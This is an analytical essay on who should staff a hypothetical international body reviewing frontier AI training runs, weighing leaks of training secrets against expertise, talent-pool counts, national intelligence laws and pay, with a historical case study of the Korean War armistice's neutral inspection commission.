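# Staffing international reviews of frontier AI training: neutral states or the leading AI powers

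## What a review team would see, and why its nationality matters

International review of frontier AI training is a proposed arrangement in which states let an outside body examine the largest AI training runs and approve, pause or refuse them. A frontier training run trains an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. No such body exists, but researchers have drafted agreements for one, partly modelled on the inspectorates that check nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Like those inspectorates, the body would have to send review teams to the places where the work is done. Most of that work is done in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and each would learn a lot from seeing the other's methods up close. Someone therefore has to decide whether reviewers should come from the two powers, from neutral states that both accept, or from a mix of the two groups.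 The answer depends on what reviewers would read and how much of it they could take away with them.

### How a training run works

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to a user's question. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets each one. The program feeds the model data, compares its output with a target, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output comes closer. It repeats this many times on thousands of specialized chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described two stages of this process in an interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe cofounder John Collison. In the first, the model learns by imitating existing text. In the second, it learns by trial and error, attempting problems while the program strengthens whatever led to good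 answers.

Training costs have grown quickly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues first measured the benefits of scale on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and said that the industry was now getting to runs of $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. He added that nobody can prove in advance what a model will do, in the way that engineers can formally verify some ordinary software. Developers find out by testing, and they keep finding out after a million people have started to use the product. A reviewer who has to decide before a run begins therefore has only a plan to examine, and must judge it by what happened in earlier runs like it.

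### What the developer would hand over

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a concrete list of the documents in such a review. It is a full draft treaty with commentary, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The researchers would have preferred to limit training by what the finished model can do. Since no one can predict that with confidence, they limit the amount of computation instead, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that chips perform. The treaty would allow training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission, ban those above 10<sup>24</sup>, and require review for those in between.

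The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art as of August 2025. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above the limit by the middle of that year. The draft would therefore stop frontier runs, apart from any its inspectorate exempted, and the review procedure would mostly apply to smaller ones. A body that did approve frontier runs would probably need at least as much documentation, so the list in Article IV is a reasonable minimum.

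Before a training run starts, the state where the developer is based (the host state) must report it to the inspectorate and give access to all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The inspectorate may ask for any other document. It agrees beforehand on small changes that the developer may make during training, and the developer reports each one it makes. On request, the developer also supplies the final model and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). If monitoring finds worrying abilities or behavior, the inspectorate can order a pause. Only American and Chinese inspectors can grant approval, and both must sign.

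Article IV does not list test results, but a power to pause a run over worrying behavior is of little use without them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is more specific about what inspectors would do when visiting an AI developer. They would review code, check that the company carries out its tests and safeguards properly, compare its conduct with its safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough to build or use), and interview staff about their concerns.

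| Material | What a reviewer could judge from it | What a reviewer could remember |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Whether the run uses only permitted methods | The methods, some of them very short |
| Training data | Whether it includes dangerous material | The mixture: which sources, in what proportions |
| Compute estimate | Whether the run stays within the limit | The size of the run |
| Changes during training | Whether the run still follows the approved plan | Which settings failed, and what cured the fault |
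| Checkpoints and final model | How abilities grow as training proceeds | The model's strengths, but not its weights |
| Test results | Whether the model has abilities that call for a pause | Which approaches worked, and how well |

The rows differ a great deal in what they expose. A compute estimate is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. The H100, an AI chip designed by the American company Nvidia, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second at the precision that Scher and colleagues use as their measure. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a week perform 16 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 604,800, or about 9.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, just short of the point at which review begins. An inspector with a chip count and access to usage records can check such a figure while learning almost nothing about how the developer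 trains its models.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish inspectors, who look at buildings and hardware, from assessors, who judge compliance from information such as code, data and models. They think an inspector walking through a data center is very unlikely to see anything highly sensitive, but they call algorithms potentially extremely sensitive. If they are right, an inspector's nationality matters fairly little, and the dispute over nationality is mostly about assessors.

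The assessor also needs rare skills. Under the MIRI draft, a reviewed run may use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues define technique broadly, to cover the structure of the model, the procedure that adjusts its weights, the selection and generation of data, how work is split among chips, and the rules of the trial-and-error stage. The assessor has to read the code and recognize when a routine with a familiar name does something new. Wasil and colleagues say that inspections of this kind require specialized expertise in AI technologies and development practices. Unfortunately, anyone who reads a method closely enough to see that it is new can also learn it.

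### Leaks of files and leaks by memory

Developers keep most of the items in the table secret. These training details (the code, data, methods, settings and results of a run) can leave a building as files or in someone's memory, and each route requires a different defense.

Ordinary security does much to prevent the loss of files. Scher and colleagues would have staff supervise and log reviewers' access to data, and would forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the facility. The weights are the easiest item to guard because they are so large. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and at two bytes each, a trillion weights fill two terabytes, far too much to memorize or copy by hand. Files do leak, but not always through a visitor. In March 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for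 Claude Code, its programming tool, in roughly 1,900 files, days after leaving close to 3,000 other files open to the public (Nolan, 2026). The source code belonged to a product, and the company could establish afterwards what had been released.

Reviewers can remember a method, a data mixture or the news that a promising experiment failed. No log or search can detect what they carry out this way, and the developer may never learn of it. Such knowledge could be valuable. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and added that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. He named no example, and he had a reason to put the value high, because he was also asking the American government for help against Chinese industrial espionage at the time.

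A simple example shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose a training run costs $500 million, and a reviewer remembers a method that gets the same result with half the computation. A rival laboratory that learns the method saves $250 million on that run alone. On a later $5 billion run it would save $2.5 billion, provided it would not have found the method itself by then. This calculation leaves out the value of remembering which experiments failed, which would save the rival money on research. Amodei told the same audience that DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars on training its model and, like Anthropic, billions on the research and other effort around it.

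Amodei later qualified his remark about $100 million secrets. When Collison raised it on Cheeky Pint, he replied that simple ideas "tend to be independently discovered" before long, and that an AI company's advantage increasingly depends on the know-how to build complicated things, which is spread across many people and harder to leak. He also estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by about a factor of four per year, which means it halves every six months. A secret that halves the cost of a run therefore saves a rival about half a year of ordinary progress, and the $250 million in the illustration is closer to a ceiling than to a typical loss.

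Half a year may still be a lot. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. Both numbers are rough and measure somewhat different things, but together they suggest that one well-chosen detail, remembered by a reviewer, could be worth about as much as the whole American lead at the time.

A reviewer would be unusually well placed to choose among a developer's secrets. Amodei says Anthropic guards its secrets much as an intelligence agency does and tells employees only what they need to know. A reviewer with a right to see all training code and data would not face those limits.

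### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control scholars call this difficulty the transparency-security trade-off. It arises when the information that would prove a state's compliance with an agreement would also make that state less secure in other hands. Trade secrets can raise much the same problem as military secrets. Harack and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including their trade secrets.

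In their analysis, the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, whether the check reveals more than it needs to, and how much the other side's spies have already learned. Training code is very sensitive, which makes the trade-off worse. The effect of espionage is harder to judge. If Amodei's suspicion is correct and Chinese intelligence already has some American methods, a Chinese reviewer would give China nothing new by reporting those methods. A ban on Chinese reviewers would then protect less than it seems to, though nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much less.

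The remaining option is a narrower check. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors might get enough access to confirm that no unauthorized run is going on, but not enough to see exactly what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal, a data center verified by both sides where agreed tests could run on secret material without exposing it. They think this kind of verification of AI development could work within a few years, given serious effort. Either approach suits a question that the parties can write down beforehand, such as whether a run exceeds a limit. But a review of a declared run must also look for faults that no one has thought to test for, which requires someone to read the code. Scher and colleagues accept this. Their plan allows a run to be refused if reviewers don't get enough access, and they list leaks of sensitive information among its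 drawbacks. Their inspectorate would also routinely pass information about declared runs to the US and Chinese governments, though the draft doesn't specify how detailed that information would be.

If a person has to read the code, the host state will want a say in who that person is. Its obvious move is to refuse citizens of the power it competes with, because they may go home to a job in a competing laboratory or to a government that can pressure them to talk. Refusing them prevents those leaks but not others. A reviewer from a neutral state can also change employers or sell what they remember, and hackers can steal from the review body whatever its staff's nationality.

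Excluding rival nationals from a review team lowers one risk of leaks, but it also removes many of the people able to notice a problem. The people most likely to notice that something is wrong with a frontier run are those who have worked on one, and many of them are American or Chinese. A leaked method reduces the lead of the host state and its companies, while a dangerous run that an inexperienced team approves could harm people in every country, including those that supplied the reviewers. How much exclusion weakens the review depends on how many qualified people remain.

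## Where people with frontier training experience work and come from

Nobody keeps a public list of the people who have run frontier training, so studies of where AI talent works usually count researchers whose papers were accepted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest academic meeting in the field. These counts are a good guide to how heavily a review body would depend on the leading AI powers, but a weaker guide to who could judge a frontier training run.

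### Counts of leading researchers

The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting, and Ma and Yang traced about 40 percent of those authors from first degree to current job. They treat everyone with an accepted paper as elite and define a researcher's origin as the country of their undergraduate degree. Of the group they traced, 57 percent came from China and 13 percent from the United States. China employed 41 percent, up from 27 percent in 2022, and the United States employed 34 percent, down from 46 percent. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the career histories come from the researchers' own profiles on OpenReview, the website through which authors submit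 papers to the conference.

The Economist applied a similar method in March 2026 to a random sample of 600 papers from the same meeting, with almost 4,000 authors. About half had started their careers in China and 12 percent in the United States. About 37 percent worked for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. The two analyses agree within a few points on the leading AI powers, but the rest of the world's share is 25 percent in the Carnegie Endowment's data and 31 percent in The Economist's.

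Both analyses continue a series begun by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which used 2022 data, still ranked the United States as the top place for such researchers to work, and people of American or Chinese origin made up 75 percent of those at American institutions. The American lead was much larger in 2019, when 59 percent of such researchers worked at American institutions and 11 percent at Chinese ones, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Anyone designing a review body that year could have assumed that most of the expertise was in one country.

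Broader definitions produce contradictory rankings. Digital Science, a data firm, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country, even though the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Differences in definition probably explain much of the conflict. Students make up 47 percent of Digital Science's Chinese total, compared with about 30 percent in the West, and a count that includes developers will cover many engineers who never publish.

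### How many people an exclusion rule leaves

The Carnegie Endowment's data allow a rough estimate of how many researchers different exclusion rules would disqualify. *The two-horse AI talent race*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Ma and Yang traced 10,280 researchers, of whom 5,903 took their first degree in China and 1,369 in the United States.

If the review body first ruled out everyone who works in China or the United States, the two leading AI powers, 2,592 of the 10,280 people in the pool would remain, about a quarter. In the pool, 5,903 researchers come from China, which lost a net 1,729 to other countries, so 4,174 work there. Another 1,369 come from the United States, which gained a net 2,145, so 3,514 work there.

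The body next rules out American and Chinese citizens who work in third countries. Ma and Yang recorded neither citizenship nor birthplace, so the first degree has to stand in for both. Of the researchers who took their first degree in China, 69 percent stayed there and about 1,830 work abroad, most of them in the United States. The Economist found that roughly 35 percent of authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree, which would be about 1,230 people. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a higher share, 38 percent for 2022. Adding the four-point rise that the Carnegie Endowment reports since then gives 42 percent, which would be about 1,480 people. That leaves roughly 350 to 600 Chinese-trained researchers in third countries.

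The American group is much smaller. The United States kept 89 percent of its graduates, so about 150 work abroad. The Carnegie Endowment's ratio is 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained one in China. If that is right, some 40 to 50 of the 150 are in China, which leaves about 100 in third countries. Altogether, 450 to 700 of the 2,592 took their first degree in one of the leading AI powers.

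The number of these people who are still citizens of the country where they were born is unknown. If half have changed citizenship, banning citizens would exclude 225 to 350 people, and also banning anyone born in either country would exclude the other half.

| Who remains | Researchers | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone traced | 10,280 | 100% |
| After removing people employed in China or the United States | 2,592 | 25% |
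| After also removing citizens of either country (assuming half have changed citizenship) | about 2,200 to 2,400 | 22–23% |
| After also removing people born in either country (first degree as a stand-in) | about 1,900 to 2,100 | 18–21% |

The last figure is probably a little high. A person born in Shanghai who took a first degree in Toronto counts as Canadian throughout.

When the bans are applied in this order, the ban on employment excludes the most people, and the bans on citizenship and birth exclude comparatively few. If the body instead ignores employers and excludes only people who took their first degree in China or the United States, 10,280 − 5,903 − 1,369 = 3,008 researchers remain. Between 900 and 1,100 of them currently work in one of the two countries, nearly all in the United States. These people, such as Indian or French engineers at American laboratories, are the most likely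 to have both a third country's passport and experience of a frontier run. A rule against people currently employed in the leading AI powers would exclude them unless they resigned first.

The number also depends on which countries count as neutral. The Economist lists lead authors on the 2025 papers by the country where they work. Its figures add up to about 1,800 outside China and the United States, but some 1,300 of these work in NATO countries, Japan, South Korea or Australia, all military allies of the United States. China might accept some of those states and refuse others. If it refused them all, about 500 lead authors would remain, or 9 percent of all those listed, including 157 in Singapore, 129 in Switzerland and 28 in the United Arab Emirates.

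Even the strictest of these rules would leave plenty of researchers. Ma and Yang's sample covers two fifths of the authors. If the untraced authors resemble the traced ones, the 1,900 to 2,100 people in the last row of the table would correspond to about 5,000 in the full list. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the worldwide ban on those weapons, has about 100 inspectors. A review body of that size would have about 50 published researchers to choose from for each post, but a published researcher may never have worked on a frontier training run.

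### Why conference authors are a poor proxy

Ma and Yang defend their sample as the people most likely to push the technology forward, and it allows like-for-like comparison over six years. But it has two serious faults as a guide to staffing a review team. Hindustan Times notes that it over-represents universities and under-represents industry, where frontier runs take place. The Economist adds that incentives to publish differ between China and America. Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, and Chinese companies tend to release their models openly, whereas the best American researchers increasingly work in laboratories that keep their results secret.

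A laboratory that stops publishing disappears from the data used to rank employers, even though its staff continue to gain experience. Google ranked first in 2022. In 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University took the top two places, and KAIST, a South Korean university, came third. This change is unlikely to mean that Peking University now has more people able to run frontier training than Google has.

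Frontier training also takes different skills from writing a good conference paper, which often tests one idea on a small model. The people who do it have to keep thousands of chips working for months, decide in what proportions to mix the data, notice when the model has stopped improving because something is wrong, and judge whether a strange test result reflects the model or a broken test. This fits Amodei's description of know-how spread across many people, and even a distinguished reviewer would probably have practiced only part of the work.

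Staff lists for particular models are scarce, but they come closer to what a review body needs to know. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included marketing, design and management staff, so the share among those who trained the model could be quite different. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory were from China.

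The best-documented Chinese team is DeepSeek's. Researchers at Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, the latest of which covers its April 2026 model, V4, and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 model, held a foreign degree.

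Many Chinese-trained researchers have worked in American laboratories, but hardly any American-trained ones have worked in Chinese laboratories. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign to change this with a visa for scientists and generous grants, but with a ratio of 30 to 1, it has far to go. If the United States refused all Chinese reviewers, it would turn away people whose former classmates already write the code under review. China would lose reviewers with experience of the largest runs anywhere if it refused all Americans, but very few of them would have worked in a Chinese laboratory.

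### Large training runs outside the two powers

Third countries also train large models, and the people who run that training are the obvious recruits for a neutral team. The developers often publish enough to estimate how much computation the training took. A common rule of thumb is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. If a model uses only some of its weights at a time, only the active ones count. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released in 2025, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The table applies this rule to Falcon 180B, from a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, and K-EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG, with DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

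| Model | Country | Active weights | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| K-EXAONE | South Korea | 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

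All four exceed the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training, but they are still far smaller than the largest American runs. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computation, estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. That is 80 times as much computation as Apertus used and more than 300 times as much as K-EXAONE used, and the frontier has advanced since then.

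France has the strongest commercial developer among these countries, Paris-based Mistral. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100. Mistral did not announce how long the run took, but if the chips worked for three months at 40 percent of peak speed, they performed about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, around a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Canada's Cohere gives the size of its Command A model, 111 billion weights, but not the amount of training text, so the rule of thumb cannot be used to estimate its training compute.

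Singapore's universities have risen quickly in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking, with the National University of Singapore at 13th and Nanyang Technological University at 16th. But recent versions of its national language model, SEA-LION, adapt models that Google and Alibaba trained. Engineers who adapt a finished model learn a lot about data and testing, but much less about what goes wrong in the months before it is finished. The Emirates also have a newer research base. AI World, a site that analyzes conference papers, singles out an Abu Dhabi university devoted to AI that was founded only in 2019.

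Despite the gap in scale, working on Apertus is direct preparation for checking a developer's code, data and changes during training, because its engineers have kept thousands of chips running together and seen a large run go wrong and recover. The team also published its data and methods, so its members are used to explaining such decisions to outsiders. But DeepSeek-V3 used about half as much computation as Apertus and is a much stronger model, so computation alone is a poor measure of a team's methods. Third-country teams' experience is probably least comparable to that of frontier developers in the trial-and-error stage of training.

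Britain is hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a large group of people with frontier experience works outside the two powers but for an American company. A rule against people employed in the United States would admit them, while a rule against employees of American companies would exclude them. A treaty's choice between these rules could determine whether many neutral reviewers with frontier experience are available.

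### What each power can demand of its nationals

The case for excluding rival nationals rests partly on laws that require citizens to help their country's intelligence services. The broadest is China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. If an intelligence officer approached a Chinese reviewer, the reviewer would apparently be legally required to help and not to tell the review body.

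People disagree about how far Article 7 binds in practice. American officials have treated it as a standing duty to spy on request. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, gave American regulators a contrary opinion from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, which argued that Chinese law did not let the government order a manufacturer to plant eavesdropping tools in its products. Huawei had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The law's text partly supports both sides. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect individuals' lawful rights. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct that work, with up to 15 days' detention in lesser cases, but the law sets no separate penalty for simply refusing to help.

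A state's hold over a reviewer may matter more than the wording. Beijing has introduced rules that let officials stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they breach export controls in a way that threatens industrial or technological security, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). A Chinese reviewer who goes home on leave could find it hard to return to work. The rules could also frighten a reviewer who examined a Chinese laboratory and reported its methods too fully to an international body.

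American law has no general duty like Article 7, and mostly restricts what foreigners may see and what Americans may pass on. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department's rules for military technology count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. The Commerce Department would therefore treat a Chinese-born engineer who became a Canadian as Canadian, while the State Department would treat the same engineer as Chinese too. So American law already contains both rules in the last two rows of the exclusion table, a test of present citizenship and something close to a test of birth.

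The Commerce rule has large gaps. It doesn't cover published research, it treats permanent residents as Americans, and it requires a license only for technology that the government controls for the country in question. Whether it covers a laboratory's training code depends on how officials categorize the code. The rule has not kept Chinese-trained researchers out of American institutions. In The Economist's sample, they are as numerous there as American-trained researchers. If Washington classified training details, the barrier would be much higher. Security clearances are normally open only to American citizens, and holders sign a lifelong secrecy agreement. A foreign reviewer would need a special exemption to read the details, and an American reviewer would need one to discuss them with foreign colleagues.

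The United States also restricts its citizens' work abroad. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a license to help certain Chinese factories produce advanced chips. A similar rule for AI could apply to a reviewer who tells a Chinese laboratory what is wrong with its training run, since a good explanation of a fault is also technical help. A treaty would have to protect reviewers from the laws of their own countries as well as those of the host state.

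Evidence on how people behave is thin, and some of it counts against blanket suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Sheehan and Zhuang also recall a series of American prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. None of this rules out quiet pressure on those who stayed. A few departures can also matter a great deal, since one of the ten who went to Chinese institutions was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers. People can return home without passing on secrets, and nobody has a reliable count of those who passed any on.

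### The pay gap

A qualified person whom both powers accept may still not want the job, because frontier AI companies pay much more. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. They estimate that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, or about four to 37 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets inspectors of every grade against senior engineers, but review teams need senior engineers. Recruiting in China would not close the gap, since salaries there have come fairly close to those in Silicon Valley, as Damien Ma told an interviewer, according to InfoCom. The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which already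 review frontier models, have to recruit from the same market.

Older inspectorates faced less competition for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that these inspectorates hire from fields with few private employers, while the AI industry would be glad to hire an AI inspector. They also warn against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on service, which already causes it to lose experienced staff. At a body that reviews AI training, such a limit would also send every reviewer back to the job market with knowledge of several developers' methods.

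Money could solve part of the problem. Paying twenty reviewers $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Paying each departing group of twenty for an extra year, on condition that they don't work for a developer, would cost another $20 million. If Amodei's estimate of falling costs is right, most of what they remember about saving computation would lose much of its value during that year.

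The obstacle is more likely to be political. Governments that pay a nuclear inspector $130,000 may be reluctant to pay an AI reviewer eight times as much, and a reviewer from a poorer neutral state would earn far more than the ministers who nominated them. The cheap alternative is to borrow experts whose governments or companies keep paying them. These experts have current experience, but their next promotion depends on the employer that lent them.

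## Korea, 1953–1957: neutral inspectors chosen by the two sides

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 relied on a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that neither side built up its forces while diplomats sought a peace settlement. Each side chose two of the four governments that supplied the commission's officers. This arrangement produced less than three years of inspections, and the inspectors saw very little in the North. An AI treaty could easily end up with the same arrangement, since the United States and China might find it simpler to nominate a few trusted countries each than to agree on one list.

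### How each side picked its neutrals

The United Nations Command, the American-led force that fought for South Korea, first wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. North Korea and its ally China refused, and in December 1951 they proposed that states outside the war inspect a few agreed places instead. The Command accepted and nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, as Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023) recount in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents. North Korea and China nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Command would not accept the Soviet Union as neutral, so in May 1952 the two sides settled on two nominees each and dropped Norway and the Soviet Union.

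*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) names four neutral nations and defines neutral nations as "those nations whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". A state could meet that definition while supporting one side in every way short of fighting. Czechoslovakia, under communist rule since 1948, gave North Korea more aid than any country except the Soviet Union and China, according to *Images shed light on work of Czechoslovakia*, an article by Olsa, then the Czech ambassador in Seoul. A stricter definition might not have helped. If a neutral state is one that both rivals accept, all four qualified, because both sides signed the agreement that named them, each accepting the other's nominees to get its own.

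In August 1952 the Swiss foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told his cabinet colleagues that the Swiss would be the neutrals of a warring party, and he dismissed the other side's nominees as satellites. The following April his ministry sent Washington a memorandum saying that Switzerland would serve both sides impartially and would not represent the side that had nominated it. The armistice did not include this declaration.

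South Korea, where half the inspections would take place, never signed the armistice, and its president, Syngman Rhee, did not regard the commission as neutral. The Swiss foreign ministry's legal adviser warned in July 1953 that Switzerland could not legitimately take part without South Korean consent, but the cabinet had already agreed to join.

### Twenty teams and ten ports

The armistice let each side bring in up to 35,000 troops a month, provided that total arrivals never exceeded total departures. New aircraft, armored vehicles, weapons and ammunition could only replace lost or worn-out ones, one for one and of the same type. All of this traffic had to pass through ten ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, some of them railway stations or airfields. Each side reported its own movements, and the inspectors were supposed to check the reports against what they saw.

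Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, gives the fullest account of the staffing. Four senior officers, one from each state, headed the commission and took turns presiding. Under them were twenty inspection teams of four officers each, two from Sweden and Switzerland and two from Poland and Czechoslovakia. Ten teams were based at the ports. The other ten waited at Panmunjom, on the line between the two armies, to investigate violations that either side reported elsewhere.

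Sweden first sent 75 people and Switzerland 96, while Poland and Czechoslovakia sent about 300 each. The Poles and Czechoslovaks brought their own supplies and communications, whereas the Swedes and Swiss relied on the American forces. The larger delegations did not have more votes or more inspectors on each team. The Czechoslovaks also brought a submachine gun for every member and 600 hand grenades because they expected a hostile reception in the South, according to Prokop Tomek in *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (2018), edited by Hays and Polišenská.

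In the North, the teams had to announce inspections two hours ahead and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week at Manpo, and the contents always matched the North Korean announcement. Sinanju had no traffic. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, described a visit to Sinuiju in November 1953 in which about thirty people, including interpreters and liaison officers, inspected two railway stations and saw boxes of apples at one and scrap metal at the other. Grafström thought that effective control would need about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

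The South was more open at first. The Swiss and Swedish members reported in May 1954 that the United Nations Command gave the teams all its documents on incoming and outgoing equipment. But Grafström complained that the Command handled its reports carelessly, which made the figures hard to evaluate. From April 1954, the South too stopped showing original documents and allowed checks on troop movements only on application.

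### The inspection at Uiju

Soon after the armistice, the United Nations Command received intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters in crates. On October 12, 1953, the Command requested what became the best-documented inspection, asking the commission to send a mobile team to the airfield at Uiju, in the far north.

The Polish and Czechoslovak delegates met secretly with Chinese and North Korean officers that same day. Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea, found the minutes in the Czech foreign ministry's archive and published extracts in the Hays and Polišenská volume. A Chinese officer, Bi Ti Lun, set two aims for the next session: to argue that no inspection was necessary, and to delay the team's departure so that there was time to prepare the airfield. But he warned the delegates not to stall so openly that the other side could accuse them of it.

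The commission's Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how anyone could have transported aircraft in that way and refused to send a team. They claimed that the side under suspicion could turn down a mobile inspection, although the armistice gave it no such right. They then objected to a formal mistake in the request, until a check of the original wording settled the matter.

The team reached Uiju on the afternoon of October 14. It searched the airfield but not the surrounding area, and found aircraft but no crates. The British government told Parliament the following May that the inspectors had seen many new combat aircraft there, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates. Whether North Korea had broken the armistice therefore depended on when the aircraft had arrived.

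An airfield's logbooks would normally show which aircraft were there and when. The Swiss member asked the base commander for them but did not get them. Jonsson describes a flat refusal, while in the British account the North Koreans said the books were not available. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been at Uiju during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign it, and the commission sent no report to the Military Armistice Commission, the body of officers from the two warring sides that handled violations.

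Five days after the team arrived, the delegates met again with their Chinese and North Korean contacts. A Czechoslovak delegate complained that the hosts had wasted more than 46 hours. He said they could have used that time to empty the airfield, leaving only bombed-out planes and a few people to show the inspectors around. Bi Ti Lun thanked him for the criticism. The delegate would have had little reason to want the aircraft moved if he believed they were there legally, though the minutes do not prove that they had arrived after the armistice.

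### What the two sides declared

By the end of February 1954, seven months into the armistice, the two sides had reported the following movements to the commission. The British government gave Parliament the figures on May 3.

| Reported movements | United Nations Command | North Korea and China |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft taken out | 2,838 | 0 |
| Combat aircraft brought in | 2,434 | 0 |
| Armored vehicles taken out | 378 | 0 |
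| Armored vehicles brought in | 62 | 0 |
| Weapons taken out | 57,548 | 9 |
| Weapons brought in | 8,189 | 1 |
| Troops arriving | 180,364 | 9,836 |
| Troops departing | 214,424 | 23,699 |

Both sides' reports showed that they had complied. Each reported more departures than arrivals, and the Command's arrivals averaged about 26,000 a month, well under the limit of 35,000. But the difference in scale is suspicious. The Command reported 18 times as many arriving troops as the other side, although according to Hansard the Chinese forces in Korea were about as large as the United Nations forces, or larger.

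The troop figures alone are weak evidence of cheating, because an army that replaces its soldiers less often has fewer arrivals to report. The equipment figures are harder to explain. North Korea and China first reported an incoming shipment of equipment on February 9, 1954. That report covered one anti-aircraft gun, which is probably the single weapon in the table. They reported no aircraft, although the inspectors had seen many new ones at Uiju.

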